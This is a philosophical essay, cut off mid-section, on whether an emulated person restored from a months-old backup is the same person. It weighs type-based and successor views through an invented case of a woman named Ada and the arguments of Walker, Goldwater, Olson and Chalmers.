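# Restoring an Emulated Person from a Stored State: Survival, Replacement and Memory Loss

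## Saving, losing and restarting an emulated person

An emulated person is a mind that runs as a computer process reproducing the workings of one particular brain, an idea many people know as mind uploading. Everything such a person remembered, wanted or was thinking would exist as values in a computer's memory. Computers routinely copy such values, so an emulated person could have a backup. If a fire destroyed the machine she ran on, her friends could start the backup on another machine, and somebody would wake with her habits and her memories up to the day of the save. Would that be the same person who was running on the burnt machine? This is a question about personal identity, the part of philosophy that asks what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another.

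*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a technical roadmap whose definitions the field still uses. It gives back-up copies as a reason for individuals to be interested in the technology, provided that "concerns about individual identity can be met", but leaves those concerns to others.

Nobody has emulated a person, or even a fly. In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a rebuttal published soon afterwards, explained that the company had connected a simplified model of the fly's wiring to a virtual body that could already walk and groom itself. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, whose median guess for the first human emulation was around 2125. Most of the people invited did not reply, so the figure is rough.

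### What a stored state would hold

An emulation is more than a good imitation. Sandberg and Bostrom give the difference in a footnote as a small piece of mathematics. Suppose a brain has a state x(t) at each moment t. An update rule f takes that state, together with the input I arriving from the senses, and yields the next one:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

Another rule, g, turns the state into outward behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model *simulates* the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same behaviour within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain if its update rule also matches f when its states are translated one-to-one into the brain's. An emulation therefore produces the same behaviour by going through corresponding internal states.

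Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating one with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation research, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a system without one individual's memories or connection strengths is a generic model and not an upload.

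In these terms, a backup, or stored state, is an inactive record of x(t) at a single time t. The update rule stays the same because anything that learning changes is part of the state, so a computer with both the rule and the record can resume the emulation from time t.

The record would certainly have to show which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. It may also need to capture the brain's momentary activity: which cells are firing, the voltage across each membrane, and where the signalling chemicals are. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, from whole modules of thought down to quantum interactions. Most participants at their 2007 workshop guessed that an emulation would need a level of detail between the fourth, which covers connections, firing and the state of each synapse, and the sixth, which adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites.

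The brain's wiring and its momentary activity seem to carry different parts of a person's mental life. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Patients wake with long-term memory and personality largely intact, so these must be stored in something that outlasts the activity. Short-term memory more likely depends on the activity itself. A person restored from a record of only the wiring and connection strengths might therefore remember her childhood but not what she was just saying. A complete record, which includes the activity, would restore both memories.

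An operator who can store the state of a running process can do several things that ordinary speech tends to confuse. *Saving* writes the current state to storage while the process continues, and the person may notice nothing. *Pausing* halts the updates without losing anything, and the same process later takes its next step. *Copying* starts another process from a state while the original still runs. The two will diverge as soon as their surroundings differ, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect that noise alone could separate them. *Moving* a process to another machine usually means copying the state there and deleting it from the first machine. *Restoration* starts a new process from a stored state after the earlier process has gone, and the new process is missing whatever happened between the save and the loss (the lost interval). *Rollback* overwrites a process that is still running with its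 own earlier state, which erases the memories formed since then even though no machine has failed.

### Ada

Ada is an emulated person. On 1 March her operators save her complete state. Over the next five months she takes up the cello and falls out with her brother. On 1 August a fire destroys the machine that runs her and everything on it. On 8 August the operators start a new process from the March state, on a machine of the same make. The woman who wakes believes that it is 1 March. She cannot play the cello, and she thinks she is on good terms with her brother. She has none of the memories or skills Ada gained in the 153 days between the save and the fire, and no copy of Ada ran during the seven days between the fire and the restart.

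Ada's story is adapted from *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (Schwitzgebel, 2026), in which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious robot, Shriya, who has a disastrous parachute jump. A week later she is restored from a five-month-old backup and feels as though she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Shriya is artificial from the start, while Ada's mind reproduces a human brain. Calling the woman of 8 August "Ada" would assume that she is the same person, so "the restored person" is a safer description.

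Small changes to the story raise problems for different answers. Suppose the operators had also started the March state on a second machine in March. A woman with all of Ada's memories up to 1 March would then have been living her own life alongside Ada since the spring, and she would still be there after the fire. Schwitzgebel has Shriya's successor appeal to a similar case. Nobody would hold the woman started in March responsible for what Ada did in July, and a woman started from the same state in August would differ only in having been started later.

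Or suppose the operators start two processes from the March state on 8 August, and two women wake with equal claims to Ada's flat. Koene (2006) raised this worry early on in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics*, asking whether, if reviving someone preserves the person, one may do it several times and let all the revived copies live at once.

In the remaining variant the stored state is damaged, so the restored person might lack ten years of memories or have a quick temper that Ada never had. Schwitzgebel thinks small faults surely do no harm, since people change in small and arbitrary ways overnight, but that with large enough faults the newcomer merely resembles the original. He sees no sharp line between the two cases. *From Brain Preservation to Reconstruction* (Wiley, 2018) summarises a workshop at which Koene proposed looking for a "neural fingerprint", a measurement that identifies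 an individual brain, and asked how far two readings could differ and still be attributed to the same individual. Such a test might help when the stored state is damaged, but it would not help with the two women of 8 August, since both would pass.

### Three questions about the restored person

Asking whether Ada survived raises several questions. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person as the original, and his reason also applies to Ada. If Chalmers had a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, and one of them was conscious, the other presumably would be too. But the twin would be a different person, so Chalmers would not survive if he were killed and the twin lived.

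The twins are *exactly alike*, but they are not *numerically identical*, that is, one and the same thing. Something can also be numerically identical over time without staying exactly alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a poker that is hot at one time and cold at another, but is the same poker throughout. The restored person is almost exactly like Ada as she was on 1 March and noticeably unlike Ada as she was on 31 July, but the Ada of 31 July is the one who was in the fire the next day and whose survival is in doubt.

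Numerical identity is also transitive, meaning that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. So if each of the two women who wake on 8 August is Ada, they are the same person, which is hard to believe of two people who can disagree with each other. Likeness doesn't raise this problem, since any number of things can be alike.

Suppose Ada learns on 31 July that the fire is coming and that she cannot escape it. Should she dread it as she would dread dying, or only as she would dread a bad case of amnesia? Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the answer need not follow from whether the woman of 8 August will be her. He considered a brain whose halves go on working in two separate bodies. Neither of the resulting people can be identical to the original, for the reason just given. Yet, as Chalmers reports the argument, the original stands to each of them in the relation that matters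 in survival, so that relation is not identity. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap separates consciousness ("mind emulation") from "personal identity emulation", but it combines being the same person and being a proper object of self-interested concern in a single criterion, which would need to be split if Parfit is right.

Arguing about Ada requires assuming, for argument's sake, that emulations can be conscious and that the stored state is complete. Both assumptions are disputed. What Chalmers calls biological theorists hold that nothing nonbiological can be conscious, so on their view a restored process would have no conscious experience. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, reports that others think the machine's parts would need the same physical interactions as the parts of a brain, which might require specially built hardware.

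Chalmers defends machine consciousness by imagining a brain's neurons being replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to either vanish all at once when a single neuron was replaced or fade while the patient sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. He finds both very implausible. The argument is strong if one already accepts that such chips are possible, and less persuasive otherwise.

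Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disagreed about what a record must include. About 70% agreed that long-term memory is stored mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, but they did not agree on how fine the detail must be. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would hold enough information to build an emulation, and a 62% chance if someone had recorded the brain's activity beforehand.

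Those doubts are about reading a state from living tissue, but Ada's state already consists of numbers in a machine, and saving it copies them. If her emulation left out something that a human brain needs, Ada also lacked it in February, so the backup did not cause the omission. Someone who considers the copy incomplete would have to think that something important about her lies in the physical machine, beyond the values it holds.

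Unlike uploading a human being for the first time, restoring Ada does not move a person from neurons to silicon. In the form of uploading that Chalmers thinks may come first, technicians freeze the brain and analyse it layer by layer, destroying it as they go. A person who believes that we last only as long as a living brain or organism does will call that death. Ada had no living brain on 31 July, so whatever ended in the fire was not an organism. Whether she was ever the same person as the human whose brain she reproduces is a separate question that need not be settled here.

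A closer comparison is the teletransporter of science fiction, which destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. As in Ada's case, the original and the duplicate have the same kind of body. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives and 31% the view that the traveller dies, with the rest uncommitted. Ada's scan, however, is five months old, whereas the teletransporter uses a fresh one.

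### Patterns and particulars

Much of the argument about Ada depends on whether her name refers to a type or a token. A *type* is a repeatable pattern, and a *token* is one particular instance of it. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* starts with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count types and four if we count tokens. The word "homework" is a type that appears three times, and the middle inscription is one of its tokens. When we say that *War and Peace* has been printed thousands of times, we are talking about the type, since nobody printed any single copy thousands of times.

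Ordinary tokens are *concrete particulars*, meaning single things, each with one place and one history. (Liebesman mentions awkward cases, such as a word carved into a rock, where the token seems to be a hole.) C. S. Peirce, the American philosopher who introduced the terms "type" and "token" in 1906, counted single events as well as single objects as tokens. This helps here because a running mind is more like a performance of a song than a book on a shelf. Programmers draw a related distinction between a class and its instances.

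The March state, then, is a pattern, and the disk that holds it is a particular. Melting the disk after copying it leaves the pattern intact. The process that ran from March until the fire was also a particular, with a location and a date on which it stopped. In the variant where two women wake on 8 August, there is one pattern at the moment of waking but two running processes. Both counts are correct, but they leave open which one is the number of people.

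Duplicating a concrete particular, such as a ring, does not bring back the original. If a jeweller makes a perfect replica of a ring lost in a lake, there is now a second ring, and the first is still in the lake. But a printer who sets a lost novel from a surviving copy has brought back the novel itself, not just something very like it. What Ada's operators do on 8 August resembles either the jeweller's work or the printer's. On the most hopeful view, it resembles the printer's, and they bring back Ada herself rather than make a replica of her.

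## The view that the person is a type and survives in any faithful copy

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, holds that a person has both a type identity and a token identity, and that copying saves only the type. On this view, when Ada's operators start a process from the March state, they bring back the type, as a printer brings back a lost novel. The token, the particular process that was running on 1 August, stays lost, like the ring in the lake.

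### Walker's argument from *Hamlet*

Copies raise an obvious problem of number. Walker imagines technicians scanning his brain and loading the record into a thousand robots, all of which wake up claiming to be Mark Walker. He sets the problem out as what he calls the no-branching argument:

1. The replicas X, Y, Z and so on of an original O are not numerically identical with each other.
2. Preserving personal identity requires preserving numerical identity.
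3. So not all of the replicas preserve the personal identity of O.

At most one of the two women who wake on 8 August can therefore be Ada. Nothing makes one a better candidate than the other, so one might conclude that neither is Ada.

Walker replies that "identical" can mean "the same token" or "the same type", and he applies both readings to *Hamlet*. If the argument is about tokens, its second premise is false, because the manuscript in Shakespeare's hand disappeared long ago and people still read the play he wrote. If the argument is about types, its first premise is false, because two people with different copies are reading the same play.

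Walker then proposes that persons work the same way. Each replica is a separate token because it has its own place, but all are tokens of one person-type. *Somaticism* is his name for the view that a person lasts only as long as a particular body does. He thinks it is right about tokens, and that the rival view, which ties survival to memory and character, is right about types.

An opponent can restate the argument so that it is about tokens throughout, which makes the first premise true for persons. Walker objects that the second premise then begs the question, since whether a person can survive as a type is what is in dispute. He also poses a dilemma about a case in which three replicas wake as the original dies. If the opponent says that none of them is the original, Walker argues, the opponent is really a somaticist. If the opponent says that exactly one is, the choice is arbitrary, like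 drawing lots to decide which copy of *Hamlet* is the real one.

The dilemma leaves out anyone who holds that a single replica would have been the original although none of three is, which no somaticist believes. The charge of begging the question is fairer, but it shows only that the premise needs support. A reader replying to Gwern's forum post *"Personal Identity and Uploading", by Mark Walker* gives two reasons for the premise. The first is that it would be surprising to learn that one is an abstract object. The second is that we ordinarily tell people apart by their bodies and never count two bodies as one person because their minds are alike. This second reason is weaker where people have backups, because we formed the habit in a world without them.

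Some things, such as *Hamlet*, survive in copies. Walker defends the claim that persons do too with two cases and an argument about which rule a society would do best to adopt.

### The predicted stroke and the nightly replacement

In the first case, aliens who can see the future tell you that you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours. You will lose many of your memories, some of your mobility and enough of your intelligence to end your career. The aliens cannot prevent the stroke, but they can build a molecule-for-molecule replica of you with healthy arteries. Only one body may go on living, and you must choose tonight. Walker compares this to choosing between an unknown Shakespeare play in his own handwriting, with the last two pages missing, and a complete copy in someone else's.

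Most people he has asked would rather have the replica live. To rule out nobler motives, he stipulates that you are choosing selfishly and would prefer life after the stroke to death. He also stipulates that if you are writing a novel, you would rather leave it unfinished than have someone else finish it. He concludes that anyone who still picks the replica must expect to survive as the replica.

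The reader who defended the second premise in reply to Gwern's post accepts the choice but not the conclusion, arguing that some things may matter more than numerical identity. Walker's stipulations don't quite rule this out. If Parfit was right that even selfish concern need not follow identity, a selfish person could choose the replica without believing that she will be the replica. The case is better evidence of what people value than of who survives, and it rests on an informal poll.

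In the second case, tiny machines have been replacing people every night. They scan each sleeping person, vaporise the body and put a molecule-for-molecule duplicate in its place. Long-departed aliens set this up to protect us from radiation that kills within three days, and scientists have only just found out. A somaticist has to say that everyone alive came into existence last night. Walker expects most people would conclude instead that they had existed for years, and would go on looking after their children and using their driving licences. If so, people who refuse to enter a teletransporter may simply fear the unknown, and their refusal is weak evidence for somaticism.

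The same reader of Gwern's post answers with an analogy. Suppose the aliens revealed that, as a lasting effect of their war, the yellow metal in our rings had atomic number 75 and not 79. We would still call it gold, and conclude that its atomic number had never been what made it gold. But we can't infer anything from this about gold in the actual world, where the number is 79. Likewise, people whose bodies vanish every night might use "same person" for something that outlasts a body, while we use it for something that does not. This is a good defence of somaticism about human beings, but a weaker one of somaticism about Ada, who may well live in a world where operators routinely copy people from machine to machine.

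Neither case includes a lost interval, because the stroke patient's replica starts from that same evening and each new body starts from that night's scan. If the aliens had only a scan from five months earlier, the choice would be harder, though many people would presumably still give up five months of memories to keep their minds.

Walker thinks that losing a token matters to some degree. He thinks this is why people hesitate to use a teletransporter just to save three weeks of travel, and he would be more upset to lose the copy of *Hamlet* he has owned since his student days than one he bought yesterday. But he treats the loss more lightly when he discusses backups. If a piano falls on your robot body and someone loads your backup into a spare, what would once have been death is "only a small inconvenience". These remarks are hard to reconcile. If a long-held token is worth something, Ada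 lost something in the fire that no backup could restore, however recent.

### Goldwater's fax machine

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) uses the fax machine to explain what sort of thing can be sent as information. A fax machine scans the marks on a sheet of paper and sends instructions to another machine, which prints the same marks on a new sheet. The original sheet stays where it was, so faxing a letter, unlike posting it, sends the message without moving the paper. Uploading a file works like faxing, so anything we can upload has to be like the message rather than the paper.

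Goldwater finds the same difference in the arts. A novelist who wants her book to survive will be content if new copies replace the old ones, but a painter will not be content with a copy if the original is gone. Scanning a novel preserves the novel, while scanning a painting preserves only an image of it. He thinks the natural explanation is that a novel is an abstract object, which can have many instances at once, and a painting is a concrete particular.

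He concludes that we can upload a mind *only if* it is an abstract object. He does not assert that minds are abstract, and he accepts that if nobody can make sense of that idea, uploading a person is impossible. People can therefore accept his argument whether they think Ada died in the fire or survived it.

The argument is a bigger problem for people who want Ada to be a particular and also to survive. They may picture her memories moving as they do in John Locke's story of a prince whose soul enters a cobbler's body and brings the prince's memories along. Goldwater compares this to delivery by post, because the soul travels with its memories. Sending only the contents is like sending a fax, which produces a duplicate. (Gradually replacing a brain's parts, he argues, is not transmission at all.) Ada's restoration is like a fax sent from March to August, because nothing left the burning machine.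 If he is right, anyone who believes that she woke on 8 August must believe that she was an abstract object all along.

A person might be like a wave rather than like paper or a message. A wave crosses a pond without taking the same water with it, yet it is a particular wave in a particular place. Perhaps a mind could pass between machines in a similar way. But a wave does not stop for five months and then continue, and if it splits in two, we still have to ask which one is the original.

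The type view solves the puzzle of the two women of 8 August by treating them as two instances of one person, just as two volumes can be copies of one book. This doesn't violate the transitivity of identity, because neither instance has to be numerically identical to the other. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, grants that the view solves these problems, but gives an example that shows how strange the solution is. Two societies each hold a scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question him at length about his work but fears that this would be traumatic, so it wants a replica instead of the man himself. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing. If a person is a type, both get Wittgenstein, so the British cannot question a replica without questioning him.

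### Can a type suffer?

Olson nevertheless finds the view impossible to take seriously, mainly because patterns do not change. If we rearrange the chairs in a room from a square into a circle, the square pattern does not become circular; the chairs stop having one pattern and start having another. Ada did change, for example when she learned the cello, so by this argument she was not a pattern.

Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, adds a problem about an imaginary thinking program that runs on two computers at once. The thinker on one machine may be happy while the thinker on the other is not. If the thinker is the program itself, the same thing is both happy and not happy. The contradiction is fairly easy to remove by naming the machine. *Hamlet* can last four hours in one theatre and two in another on the same night, and the program could likewise be happy on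 one machine and unhappy on the other.

The objection that abstract objects cannot change is harder to answer. Goldwater suggests some replies, without claiming that they are decisive. An author can revise a book, and not merely a copy of it, so some abstract objects do change. Even if abstract objects strictly do nothing, the physical things that embody them can act. Someone who believes, with Descartes, that he is an immaterial soul may still say "I can run fast", although only his body runs. Perhaps Ada can likewise say "I am in pain" when the physical thing that embodies her is in pain.

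The comparison with Descartes does little to support the view. In his account, the soul leaves physical activity to the body, but the soul itself thinks and feels. If Ada is a type, the process does everything, including feeling pain and dreading the fire, and that process ended on 1 August.

Walker avoids much of this trouble, since on his account a person is a token as well as a type, and the token can do the thinking. He also doesn't insist that types exist over and above their tokens; he says that philosophers who doubt it can still agree that two people are reading the same play. But then "the type survives" may mean only that another token exists just like the old one, which is less comforting. Walker quotes the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who objects that identity is literal sameness and not exact similarity. Walker replies that in cases like the stroke, exact similarity may be all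 the identity we want, which is again a claim about what matters to people.

Another test of this view is whether it can account for love. According to *Reading Williams* (1999), a set of course notes from Pomona College, Bernard Williams contrasted person types with person tokens, and he and Anthony Quinton disagreed about which account of identity best explains why we care about particular people. Parfit thought that nobody could love a type as one loves a person. Goldwater replies that people love symphonies, and not only performances of them. On 8 August, Ada's brother might love her in this way, since he has no reason to prefer one of the two women to the other. That is harder to believe a year later if he has spent the year with only one of them.

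### Could the fire have destroyed her?

A complete stored state is a very long string of numbers, and fire cannot destroy numbers. In *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, Wiley (2023) defends the idea that persons are types and accepts that types "exist all at once and eternally". Copying out Beethoven's Fifth adds a manuscript but no new symphony. If Ada is such a type, she existed before anyone built a computer, and the fire did not end her, nor would it have done so if it had also destroyed the backup. Olson regards a similar consequence as a reason to reject the view: a program exists as soon as someone has thought of its instructions, so if programs could think, there could be artificial thinkers in a world without computers.

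The best reply distinguishes existing from living. Most of Sophocles' plays are lost. If plays are eternal types, the missing ones still exist, but they are lost in the sense that nobody can read or perform them. Similarly, a person-type is alive while some process embodies it, and lost for good when no process does and no record remains. By that standard, Ada was not alive during the seven days when no process embodied her, but she would have been lost for good only if the backup had burned too.

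A defender could say instead that a type exists only while something embodies it. On that view, Ada ceased to exist for a week, unless a record on a disk embodied her. Wiley considers and rejects this option, because we can easily think about people who might have lived but never did.

Separating existence from life gives "lost" a sensible meaning, but it also changes what was bad about the fire. A fire cannot harm an eternal type. Ada had reason to fear that a process would stop, and that process is a particular, not a type. The fire also left no record of her as she was on 31 July, with the cello and the quarrel. Like the play in Shakespeare's own hand, the March state is missing its last part, but in Ada's case no complete copy exists.

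### How much can the type leave out?

Whether the March state is an incomplete copy of Ada or a perfect copy of somebody else depends on which type she is. If she is her exact state, the woman who wakes is not the person who was in the fire, because the states of 1 March and 31 July are different. But then Ada also becomes a new person at every update that replaces x(t) with a different x(t+1). Even a backup taken one second before the fire would restore someone who no longer existed when the fire began.

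The type must therefore be coarser than the exact state, so we need a principle for what it may leave out. Novels have one because readers share conventions about which marks matter, so *Moby-Dick* survives a change of typeface. In a further reply to Gwern's post, a commenter imagines that we find a device on which aliens have recorded a message. Without knowing the aliens' conventions, we would have to duplicate the whole device to copy the message. The commenter argues that people are like the device, because no convention settles which features of a human being specify the person. This is less true of Ada, because whoever built her emulation had to decide which details of a brain to keep. But that decision was about what the process needs to run properly, and it does not settle whether the type can leave out five months of her life.

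Goldwater argues that the problem is no worse for *Moby-Dick* plus or minus one comma than for material objects, since many slightly different collections of atoms have an equal claim to be any given object. That may be enough for a comma, but the 153 days Ada lost are a much larger difference.

Suppose, then, that the type consists of Ada's character and older memories, which hardly changed between March and July. In the variant where the operators also started the March state on a second machine in March, the woman on that machine had the same character and older memories, so she was Ada too. Without the fire, the two might have lived apart for thirty years, neither knowing what the other was doing, and still have been one person. An even broader type would include every life that the update rule could have produced from Ada's earliest stored state. It would cover the Ada of July, but also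 a woman who started from that state, lived among strangers and became someone Ada would not recognise.

Zuboff's *One self* (1990) gives a different reason to distrust fine-grained types. If you could exist only as one detailed pattern of experience, memory or genes, it would be an enormous coincidence that nature ever produced yours, and Zuboff concludes that your existence depends on no such pattern. The coincidence is less impressive than it looks, because a lottery winner could also call it an enormous coincidence that her ticket was drawn, and people whose patterns never occurred are not here to be counted. At most, the argument favours a coarser type, but it does not identify which one.

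A more natural principle ties the type to a history. *The Identity of Types*, a blog post that discusses people restored from backups in science fiction, proposes that a type stays the same over time through continuity, such as continuity of memory. But the kind of continuity that could link Ada's March and July states is a relation between particular states, each of which produces the next. If that relation determines who is who, the type adds little to the account of identity.

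Wiley also ends up relying on such a relation. He says that two copies represent separate types once they differ, and he links them to their common past by treating personal identity as a one-way relation that runs from a later person back to an earlier one whose memories she continues. By this rule, the woman of 8 August and the Ada of 31 July were both once the Ada of 1 March. But the woman of 8 August was never the Ada of 31 July, because her memories stop five months too soon. Wiley thinks it is a mistake to ask who one *will* become, so he would not let Ada put the question that way on the eve of the fire. It can still be asked backwards from 8 August, and even on his version of the type view, the answer is that the woman who wakes was never the woman in the fire.

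## The view that restoration makes a new person

Perhaps the woman who wakes on 8 August is a new person, Ada's successor. On this view, she has Ada's character and Ada's memories up to 1 March, but her own life began that morning, when the operators started her process. Ada's life ended a week earlier, in the fire. The successor may be as conscious as Ada was, and as much a person, but she is mistaken about her age.

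### Sending a person by telegraph

Olson's objection that patterns cannot change is part of his attack on what he calls the *central dogma* of transhumanism, the idea that technology could literally transfer a person from a human organism to a computer. He took the name from molecular biology and does not mean it as an insult. The dogma assumes that there could be conscious, intelligent people in computers, that you or I could become one of them, and that engineers could some day bring this about. Olson grants the existence of computer people for the sake of argument, but denies that this means we could become them, just as gods might exist without any of us being able to become one.

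Olson's own explanation of why we could not move into a computer starts from the claim that we are made entirely of matter. A material thing can replace all its parts over the years, as a human body more or less does, but Olson holds that it cannot replace them all at once, because some of the old matter has to be there while the new matter arrives. On his view, this is why nobody can send a stone, a shoe or a dog by telegraph. Scanning a brain, like faxing a letter, leaves the original where it was. Olson writes that you could never point to a computer and truthfully say that it was once an embryo of a few dozen cells.

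He thinks that we are biological organisms, a view called *animalism*. Ada was never an organism, so we cannot infer from animalism about human beings what would end her life. An animalist could accept that she was a person of another kind, with her own conditions of survival, or deny that she was a person at all.

The premise about matter applies more widely, to stones as well as animals. If Ada was a material thing, she was presumably the machine that ran her, or part of it, in which case she burned. The machine of 8 August is the same make, but it contains nothing that was ever part of her.

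This view implies that people in computers could not survive by moving between machines. Transhumanists, as Olson describes them, expect such people to escape damaged hardware this way, and to travel as easily as we send email. If Olson is right about matter and Ada was her hardware, an operator who copied her to a better machine overnight and wiped the old one would have killed her. After forty such "moves", the emulated person would be the forty-first in a series of different people, each of whom lived only until the next move.

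Olson argues that anyone who believes in uploading must deny that Ada was her hardware. If programming a computer in the right way turned the computer itself into a person, and uploading also brought a human being into it, there would be two people in one machine. One would have been a human and the other an unthinking computer, but both would seem to remember the same childhood, and neither could find out which she was. Olson considers this absurd. He concludes that if people can move into computers, no computer is ever a person, and a person at best "inhabits" one. Someone who denies that people can move into computers may still say that Ada was a machine.

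Others would say that Ada was a process the machine carried out, rather than an object. The premise about matter applies less neatly to processes, but processes are particulars too. If a power cut ends a concert in Leeds and a week later a different band in York starts again from the third song, the York audience hears the same music at a second concert.

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, reaches a similar conclusion about minds. He imagines two people reading *Ulysses* at the same time and pace, so absorbed that they think of nothing else. Their minds match exactly while this lasts, but it would be strange to say that they had become one person, and then two again when one of them looked up. Hauskeller infers that a mind always belongs to a particular self, and that a self can't be copied because only information can be copied and a self is not information. The example does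 show that having the same thoughts is not enough to make two people one. But the two readers came to their thoughts separately, whereas the restored person has hers because Ada had them first, and the example doesn't settle whether that matters.

These doubts do not depend on any one theory of what people are. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, considers whether uploaded people would be souls, computers, patterns or simulated objects, and finds problems with each view. He adds that, whatever we are now, it seems doubtful that copying someone's mental states to a computer would move that person there.

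### A copy made while the original is alive

Chalmers gives an argument for the pessimistic view that does without any theory of matter. Suppose that technicians uploaded Dave yesterday without harming his brain. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that Dave's house and friends still belong to BioDave, and that DigiDave, though he presumably has some rights, does not have those. The obvious reason is that BioDave is Dave. The argument then runs:

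1. When the original brain survives the upload, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the upload destroys the brain either.
3. So when the upload destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

The technicians may do exactly the same thing with the data in both cases, with the only difference being what happens to a brain in another room. Destroying that brain removes the other claimant to the house, but it is hard to see how it could turn DigiDave into Dave.

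Backups suit this argument even better than uploads do, because saving Ada's state did her no harm. A woman started from the March state in March would have been in DigiDave's position. If she would not have been Ada, it is hard to see why the same record should yield Ada in August just because it was stored until then and the original has since burned. Chalmers treats reconstruction from an old brain scan as ordinary uploading with a delay, during which the original person may go on living, and thinks that much the same answers are available.

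One way to avoid this problem is a *closest-continuer* theory, under which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, provided the relation is close enough. BioDave is the closest continuer while he exists, and DigiDave takes over if he does not. Ada could then have continued as herself until the fire and as the woman of 8 August afterwards. Chalmers remarks that some people will find this makes survival "unacceptably extrinsic", meaning that it would depend on something besides the two people and the connection between them.

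Suppose, for example, that a thief has copied the disk, and on the morning of 8 August he starts the March state on his own machine at the same moment the operators start theirs. The two women are equally close to Ada, so neither is *the* closest, and neither is Ada. The woman in the operators' laboratory would have been Ada if not for the theft, even though the theft changed nothing about her or how she came to exist.

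Olson makes the same objection to the rule that psychological continuity is enough for survival provided it does not branch. For all he knows, he writes, Martians are scanning his brain right now and starting a copy. Under the rule, he would then cease to exist in the middle of a sentence, and a new person with false memories of his life would finish it without noticing. The rule could be amended to say that the original survives whenever his body does, but Olson asks why the body should suddenly count when the point of uploading was that people can do without their bodies. Logically, two copies cannot both be the one original, but that does not explain how making the second copy could stop the first from being him.

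The principle that identity cannot depend on what happens to someone else is open to question, since many other facts about people do. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, even if he dies on another continent and she doesn't learn of it for weeks. A closest-continuer theorist might say that "Ada" is a little like a title, which passes to whoever has the best claim. That seems tolerable for settling who owns the flat, but it is much harder to accept as an answer to whether I will be the one who feels tomorrow's toothache.

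In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) thinks that once he presses the button on the scanner, he will either go on having experiences or not, and that the difference is as plain as that between falling asleep and dying. But he also thinks nobody knows what makes an experience his, even from one day to the next, so his only answer to whether the upload would be him is "Who knows!" This leaves the successor view possible but gives little reason to believe it.

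Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as one of fission, like that of the two half-brains in two bodies. On this view, Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, in whatever sense of "survive" matters, although he is identical to neither. The optimist therefore concedes that DigiDave is not Dave, and can't easily explain why BioDave should keep the house. Chalmers is unsure, but his instincts favour optimism, partly because of a separate argument about replacing a brain piece by piece.

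Olson doubts that a copy has even the relation that matters. His doubt arises from considering what he thinks is the best defence of the central dogma, the theory that things have *temporal parts*. On this theory a person extends through time much as a railway line extends through space, and her adolescence is a part of her as a stretch of track is part of the line. If any collection of parts makes up a whole, as defenders of the theory often say, then there is already an object that consists of you until midnight and your computer from then on, even without an upload. There are therefore many objects that jump from a body to a machine, and the difficulty is to say which of them are people. Olson suggests that such an object is a person only if its earlier stages have a selfish reason to care about its later ones.

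Olson tests whether uploading preserves what matters in survival by imagining a kidnapping. Criminals will scan your brain harmlessly, start a computer person from the scan, and then torture one of you, but they let you choose which. If uploading preserved what matters, a purely selfish person would have no preference. Olson would far rather they tortured the computer person, and suspects that if he were completely selfish he would not care about the computer person at all. He does not think destroying the original could change this, because what matters in survival, like identity, should not depend on a third party.

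Olson admits that he is not very confident and that his reactions may be mistaken. They are also the reactions of someone who has had one body all his life. If kidnappers had offered Ada the same choice in February, between the woman on her present machine and a woman they would start on the machine beside it, she might have felt as Olson does. If her operators had moved her every few weeks, she might also have wondered what was special about the machine she happened to be on.

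### Two beginnings

John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence. If Ada went out of existence in the fire, and the woman who woke a week later is Ada, then Ada began twice. Locke did not hold the successor view about persons. He based personal identity on consciousness, and he knew that sleep interrupts consciousness every night. So his principle counts against Ada surviving through restoration only if the fire interrupted her existence, not just her thinking.

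The fullest modern treatment of the problem comes from the philosophy of religion. In *The possibility of resurrection*, van Inwagen (1978) writes as a Christian who believes that human beings are wholly material and so finds it hard to see how the dead could live again. He imagines monks who claim to own a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting, which they say Arians burned in 457 and God re-created in 458. Van Inwagen replies that not even an all-powerful being could have done this. God could make a perfect copy, but it would date from after Augustine's death, so Augustine would never have touched it.

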